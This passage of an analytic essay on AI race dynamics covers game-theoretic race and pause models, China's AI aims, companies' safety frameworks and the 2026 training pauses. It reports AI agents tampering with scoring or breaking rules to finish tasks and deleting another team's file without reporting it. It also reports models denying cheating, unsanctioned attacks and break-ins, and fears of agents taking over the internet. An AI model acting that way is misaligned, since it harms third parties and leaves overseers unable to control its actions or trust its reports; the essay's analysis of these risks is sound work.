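In Roussel and colleagues' model, enough danger makes both states pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, its size makes no difference to the choice between deploying first and letting a rival do so.

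For example, suppose a powerful AI has an 85% chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy, and would cost each side 500 if it went wrong. The expected loss from disaster is 15% of 500, or 75. A state with no rival should deploy only if a safe AI would be worth more than 100, because 0.85 × 100 just covers the 75 and the 10. But a state that expects its rival to deploy will bear the 75 anyway. If the winner takes everything, that state should deploy if a safe AI would be worth more than 11.8, because 0.85 × 11.8 just covers the 10.

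The paper calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as the harm from a disaster increases. Doubling that harm raises the upper limit from 100 to 188 and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can lower the chance of disaster, and its rival may pause too. In the suicide region, each state assumes the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. Whether fear of disaster restrains a state therefore depends on a third belief, about how its rival would respond if the state held back.

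They agree on the winner's advantage. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the loser is guaranteed about 47% of the prize.

Fear can even make a developer race harder, if it thinks its rival is more careless. Suppose the state in the example believes that its rival's AI would be safe only 75% of the time. Deploying first then cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 50, more than the cost of deploying. The state would therefore deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it. The paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". The reasoning behind it closely resembles what Coxon described among Anthropic's staff.

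### Can talk of a race create one?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the decision to race depends on a guess about a rival. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. If the second estimate were 5%, it would hold back. Anyone who exaggerates China's plans could therefore lead the United States to start a race when China wasn't racing, and China might then join in response.

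In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about race rhetoric and distinguished its risks from those of an actual race. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real events, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's announcement of ambitious goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" in a passage quoted by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

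An article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors collects examples of companies using the story. In 2017 Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. Companies evidently benefit from the story, which is a good reason to check it, but it could still be true.

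There is less evidence that American talk of a race changes what China does. In 2025 the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Afterwards, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the plan had made life much harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. That is one person's remark, passed on by an American researcher.

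Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a military advantage decisive enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. But the prospect of such an advantage would give China good reason to attack the American project before it was finished. An AI that powerful would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could use it to take over their own country.

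They conclude that well-informed states should prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10, which is an invented number. If it were worth only 3, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

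### The case that the race is real

The best-known argument for racing is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance over everyone else, and thought the Chinese Communist Party would come to realize this. He therefore argued that America should build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety if necessary, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

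If the technology is as powerful as Aschenbrenner believes, any government that understands it will want it first, whatever Americans say. This argument doesn't depend on China racing already, so evidence that Beijing has modest aims today only partly answers it.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes that China would not go to war to stop the American project and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little interest from the Trump administration in using it that way. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres, and so profits from the build-out he recommended.

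Later defenders tend to treat the race as an established fact. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Few officials have so openly cited rivalry as a reason to accept less safety. Others point to Chinese companies. Soon after a public call in October 2025 to ban superintelligence, a critic at the American Enterprise Institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

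In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) challenge the belief in a lasting advantage, arguing that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly to sustain one. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, but its release showed that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek had R1 four months later. The American lead in stealth aircraft has lasted for decades because it depends on factories and hands-on experience, which are harder to copy.

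The main exception would be AI that improves itself so quickly that a small lead keeps growing. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would limit the pace. This part of their case is the most open to challenge, since developers already use agents heavily in their own research.

### What China seems to want

China's published plans mostly treat AI as a tool for the economy. According to Transformer, the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention superintelligence or AGI, and in the five-year plan released in March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence",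 at least judging by what it says and does in public.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that these companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

Americans are not the only ones who talk of a race. In September 2026, Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* described an escalating contest over models in which the major countries treat AI as the high ground of future development. But this contest is over models, energy and industry, and it has no single finish line.

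On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026). In it, Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

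If Chinese leaders share this view, they take seriously the same rapid self-improvement that worries many American researchers. But Qing Yuan describes it as a danger rather than a prize, and blames unilateral export controls for the loss of trust between great powers. The essay's remedies include room for industry to experiment and cooperation that starts with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. Qiushi's website repeated these remedies in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). As jacquesthibs points out, the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

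Other official statements are mixed. In September the foreign ministry dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". That same month, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Beijing added loss of control to the risks in its AI safety framework. Thorbecke also argues that a party so concerned with control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked.

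In Roussel and colleagues' model, Beijing's public position suggests a fairly high C and a W well below 1, values that favour a pause. Beijing could make the same public statements while running a secret programme, although such a programme would probably need data centres too large to hide.

### Cases that separate the explanations

If beliefs are the deeper cause, behaviour should change when beliefs change and competitors stay the same. The change of US administration in 2025 comes close to this. Under Biden, key officials came to believe that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to cut off China's supply of chips. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

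China was still the rival, but the new administration loosened the chip controls and redefined winning as getting the world to use American technology. Yet it kept talking about a race, and used the race to justify lighter regulation. A belief in short timelines therefore seems to have influenced how the United States competed more than whether it saw itself as competing. The case is imperfect evidence, because many of the new officials had ties to technology companies and investors, and because they still expected the winner to gain a great deal.

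The R1 shock also changed beliefs about the gap more than it changed the gap itself, but there was little sign that it affected testing or agents.

Conversely, competition can increase while beliefs stay the same, and ordinary competition seems to be enough to speed up launches. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI reportedly brought GPT-5.2 forward, though it had no obvious reason to revise its view of superintelligence. Boeing also didn't need to expect lasting dominance to hurry the 737 MAX.

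Short timelines can also make people want to slow down. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, although their rivals were as close as ever. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. In the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and rejected a slowdown because China might catch up.

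Both men thought that losing to China would be disastrous, but only Amodei gave comparable weight to the danger of the technology itself. Believing that powerful AI is near can therefore lead to racing or to restraint. Belief in a winner's advantage leads more consistently to racing, and it probably matters most for resistance to a pause, because opponents fear losing a lead for good.

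## Which safety practices survive competition?

Rivals can copy each other's precautions as well as each other's cuts to safety. Carmakers advertise their crash-test results, so a company with a bad score has a reason to improve. Anthropic argues that AI developers can also compete on safety, which it calls a race to the top.

### Anthropic's argument

If a company adopts a strict safeguard and still succeeds, that suggests its rivals could do the same. Customers may then ask other developers for the safeguard, researchers may prefer employers that have it, and regulators can more easily require it. These pressures could lead rivals to adopt it even if they care only about money.

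In its own account, Anthropic (2026) focuses mostly on influencing rivals and lawmakers. It hoped that publishing a safety framework would lead other companies to write similar ones, and that these would become industry standards or shape new laws.

The argument also gives Anthropic a reason to race. A careful company that falls far behind is unlikely to persuade others to be careful, so Anthropic has to stay near the frontier, which adds to the pressure on everyone else.

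### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then promises, such as adding stricter safeguards if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

OpenAI published a safety framework after Anthropic did, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But Google's came out only days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised governments they would publish one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, shortly before the next summit. Anthropic's example therefore explains OpenAI's framework better than it explains the later ones.

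The frameworks have changed some company practices. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic built programs called classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. It activated the safeguards that include them in May 2025. Some competitors have added similar filters against biological weapons.

A company can change safety rules that it set for itself. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed and less reliable tests.

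The copies were not very binding either. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, crossing a danger threshold doesn't trigger a set procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

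Weaker rules can also spread by example. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The revised policy does favour a race to the top in one way, by promising that Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is more effective at a similar cost.

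### How other practices have fared

The table covers the other main practices and draws largely on the institute's findings. A system card is much the same as a model card, and a bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who find flaws.

| Practice | State in 2026 | Does it delay a launch? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Leading developers publish them, sometimes late | Barely | Yes |
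| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Well documented at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with gaps at Meta and xAI | By days or weeks | Partly |
| Trials of how much a model helps people cause harm | No company ran one for the models the institute graded | By much longer | Yes, if published |
| Outside evaluation | Common among the leaders, but short and rarely independent | By days or weeks | Partly |
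| Security against theft of models | Mostly secret | It can slow research | Rarely |
| Bug bounties | The leaders and Meta offer them | No | Yes |
| Sharing information about threats | Takes place through an industry body | No | Rarely |
| Joint tests between rivals | OpenAI and Anthropic ran them in 2025 | No | Yes, if published |

Outside evaluation has survived competition, but developers still control much of it. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished their tests only after the company's own staff had been using the model widely for some time. The delay matters because an agent can do damage inside a company before it goes on sale, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

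Outsiders still publish unwelcome results. The British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). With its protective filters switched off, the model attacked software outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

Security is the hardest practice to judge, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. Anthropic has kept its existing protections, but in May 2025, the month it activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. In 2026 it moved protection against theft by governments from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

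Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but outsiders can't tell how much they share. OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models were more visible, since each company published its findings. Those models were already on sale, so neither company had to delay a release to wait for the results.

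### Time, visibility and law

Safety practices that take little time seem more likely to survive competition. Many capability tests are quick, and leading developers still run them. A trial with people in a real laboratory takes much longer. Anthropic supported one to learn whether its models increased biological risks, but by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. The results were also ambiguous, so even a developer without rivals might lose interest in these trials, but it could at least wait for the results before building its next model.

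Safety practices that outsiders can see are also more likely to survive, though visibility may protect the appearance of a practice more than its substance. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to put pressure on companies' reputations. Most large developers now publish a safety framework, but few include numerical thresholds that would let outsiders tell when the company had broken its promise.

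*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers some evidence that companies could promise more. It scored frameworks on governance and other subjects, giving Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. The study suggests that low scores could reflect companies' choices more than limits on what is feasible, since competitors had already made stronger commitments. It also suggests that developers of less capable models may face less outside pressure.

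One advantage of a legal requirement is that a company that complies knows its rivals must comply too. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act also gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Signing the European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but the code offers companies a way to meet obligations under the EU's AI Act.

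As these deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, but all except xAI weakened their promises about pausing in the same documents. This is fairly good evidence that law protects the publication of frameworks, which it requires, but not the promises that companies choose to put in them.

The penalties are also small. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which a company at the revenue threshold earns in less than 18 hours. Embarrassment may deter a large developer more than the fine does.

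Independent auditing will be a better test of what government pressure can do, because the institute's reviewers found almost none. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describe three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. For now, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

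### What customers will pay for

Customers might protect safety without any law if they paid more for safer models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers and the provider doesn't.

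The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for travellers. A safer model saves the agencies money, and the provider gets part of that saving through higher fees. Because the same training benefits every agency, it is more profitable for the provider when there are more agencies.

Suppose the agencies pay a fixed subscription and still do some safety training themselves. The provider then chooses an amount of training n, where an untrained starting model counts as 1:

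n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ)).

Here m is the number of agencies, and φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. ρ measures how well the provider's training carries over to the agencies' tasks. λ is an agency's training cost, and λₚ is the provider's. If φ and ρ are both 0.5 and the training costs are equal, n is (m/4)², which is 4 for eight agencies and 16 for 16 agencies.

The whole industry's profit would be highest at (m/2)², which is four times the amount the provider does in both cases. The provider does less because it pays for all of its training but captures only part of the benefit.

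More spending by the provider doesn't necessarily make the chatbots safer. As long as the agencies do some training themselves, they cut it by enough to cancel the benefit of the provider's extra training. Total training also falls as more agencies enter, because each one sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. More agencies increase the total only when the provider trains so much that the agencies do none themselves. If the provider charges by use, it also spends less when the agencies' products are more alike and so compete more closely.

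Tsoy's assumptions matter even more for the race to the top. The analysis assumes a single AI provider, so travel agencies compete but AI developers don't. It also assumes that safety training costs money but neither delays a release nor makes the AI less useful, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The analysis gives a reason to expect developers to keep safeguards against errors that embarrass their customers, but a travel agency has little reason to pay extra for protection against biological weapons.

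### Nine developers in one race

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Developer | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
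| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The reviewers relied mainly on public information, so these grades measure openness as well as safety, and a secretive company can look careless. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice.

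Even so, rivalry alone doesn't easily explain such large differences. The three companies at the American frontier have the three best scores, although they compete directly with one another. They may have more money for safety, or attract more attention from regulators and journalists. Perhaps the companies trailing them also feel more pressure to catch up, though the grades can't show that.

Changes over time are more informative, because a common cause could make every company less careful even if they started from different levels. Since the previous winter, grades had fallen for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, stayed the same for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, and risen for Meta. A more intense race could explain the four declines, but Meta was in that race too. The comparison is rough, since the institute added two indicators and xAI did not answer its survey this time.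 Four companies with quite different grades retreated from promises to pause, which fits a common cause better than the grade changes do.

### How often their models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how models behave instead of what their makers publish. One of its tests counts how often an agent cheats, for instance by tampering with the scoring or breaking a rule to finish a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

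The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for Anthropic's models and the two worst performers.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
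| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in overall cheating rates mean little. If one of the two OpenAI models cheated 7.5 percentage points more often in a single scenario and they were otherwise identical, their overall rates would differ by 0.3 points. The larger differences are harder to dismiss, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

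A low rate on this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating is also a result of training, not one of the four choices. A hurried developer might spend less time correcting it, but one with plenty of time might also fail to. The cheating rates are therefore weaker evidence about rivalry than a record of how each company divided its time would be.

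Cheating rates among Google's models span 55 percentage points, almost as much as the 62-point range across the whole table. Some of this spread may reflect progress, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation. But Gray Swan dates its reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon only six days apart, and Hydrogen's cheating rate was more than twice Neon's. Google's fear of being late probably changed little in those six days, so the difference more likely comes from the models' design or training.

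## Why do developers not stop alone, and what would make them stop together?

Competition should erode pauses before other precautions, because a pause consists entirely of delay. Four large developers have weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Yet in 2026 the heads of several of these companies called for slower development, and OpenAI stopped part of its training without waiting for other developers. Whether a developer stops depends on what it would gain by racing and what it expects its rivals to do.

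### Two games

Game theorists describe this choice with two simple games in which two developers each decide whether to stop or keep racing. The payoffs below are invented. Each pair lists the developer's payoff first and its rival's second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the rival does:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

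If its rival stops, a developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by stopping. If its rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and nothing by stopping. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. Promises don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own.

An assurance game needs only one change. Suppose that racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a hurried AI could also harm the company that built it:

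| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer now does best by stopping if its rival stops, but still does best by racing if its rival races. If it thinks its rival will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so it should stop if p is above 50%.

A joint pause is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose the pause fails if even one rival keeps racing, and the rivals decide independently. With two rivals, each must be 71% likely to stop for there to be a 50% chance that both do. With five rivals, each must be 87% likely to stop, and with ten, 93%.

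Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating developer 75% of the time, early enough for its rival to resume racing before either gains a lead. Cheating is then worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. A developer that stops also loses less when its rival cheats, since it now gets 0.75 on average. It should therefore stop if it is more than 20% confident that its rival will. But if inspectors catch cheating less than half the time, a developer still does better by racing.

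It is hard to tell from AI developers' behaviour whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games nobody stops while a rival races. We would expect a developer in an assurance game to offer to stop if others do, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer if it was sure nobody would accept. A third possibility comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm that faces enough danger does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

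### Would stopping alone help?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the main argument against stopping alone. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a later report, quoted by the website *What's Happening Now*, the company accepted that one lab could pause immediately but argued that this would mainly change which lab was in the lead.

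The strength of this argument depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year. The rival catches up after three months and carries on. The frontier is then three months behind where it would have been, and the developer that stopped ends the year nine months behind its rival. A pause of only three months would have slowed the frontier just as much and left the two companies level. The argument is strong against a long pause by one company, or any pause by a company in second place, but much weaker against a leader that pauses for about as long as its lead. Such a pause would also slow rivals if they learn from the leader's models.

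Critics also think the argument is self-serving. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before it called for a coordinated pause. The analyst Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the call was more about strategic marketing than restraint.

A developer may argue that if it stopped, a less careful company would take its place. Its motives don't settle whether the argument is sound, but a bigger problem is that any developer can make it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all believe it, none of them stops, and at most one can be right about being the most careful. Anthropic has the best grades from the Future of Life Institute, which gives its version some support, but a C+ doesn't indicate a large margin of safety.

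Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposed that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. He claimed that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. His proposal still shows that a leader has options between stopping completely and using its best model to pull further ahead. Howard was challenging Anthropic to act on its stated worries, and does not himself want to slow AI down.

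The remaining reply is that one developer's example can influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes how this works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

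Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can set an example without leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that these concessions undermine the case for racing to the front, especially for anyone who thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. Getting rivals to follow an example is also better evidence about safeguards than about pauses, because a rival can copy a safeguard without the launch delay that a pause requires.

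### How the written promises changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed an exception from the start. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version broadened it, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

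OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to quietly lower its safeguards to match a competitor's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

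Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause, mainly because a careful company would fall behind if others did not match it. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it was reacting to a race it expected rather than to a particular rival's carelessness.

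Two other reasons would have applied even to a company with no competitors. Anthropic found that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that the strongest standard of security against theft is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Williams and Freund mention another flaw in the old promise, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force an expensive pause.

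In place of the old promise, an appendix to the new policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
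| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the first promise, Anthropic accepts that a leader has time to wait. The second resembles the best strategy in an assurance game, which is to be careful if everyone else is. But one careless competitor would release Anthropic from it.

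Both promises of delay also apply only to very advanced AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a model as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has become dramatically faster, probably because AI is automating research. For the second condition, the company would look for progress at least twice as fast as it would otherwise expect. Because OpenAI and Google are so close behind, Anthropic would also rarely have clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model.

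In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This keeps a pause possible but doesn't commit the company to one. Williams and Freund at first disliked the removal of the old promise but came to view it more positively, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would keep it. They also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have moved other companies and governments to act.

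### From a conditional offer to a real pause

On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the report *When AI Builds Itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that AI might soon design its own successors with little human help. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

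PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that Anthropic would slow down only if other frontier developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify. According to Fortune (2026), several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

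In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but it did not ask any company to stop.

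John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, where two developers may both want to stop but race anyway because neither knows what the other wants.

OpenAI acted first and alone. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run remained on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

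OpenAI paused training because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and tests suggested that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. Altman said that OpenAI would act whenever capabilities seemed to be moving faster than safety, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

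Competitive pressure on OpenAI was strong at the time. Its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had announced revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed that it was not catching up. If rivalry were all that mattered, OpenAI should have been very reluctant to stop.

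But in some ways, OpenAI gave up little by pausing. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones. The new safeguards may have delayed OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's activity takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. At that rate, a ten-week training run would take 12 weeks if it consisted entirely of monitored activity and OpenAI could not get more chips.

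OpenAI later paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. One employee had written in July that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", but OpenAI showed that a developer may make a short, partial pause alone after an accident. A company seems less likely to stop alone for a year because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

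### The September agreement and the White House Accord

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow capability gains so that safety work could keep up, a policy he calls pacing. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how large groups of agents could misbehave. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

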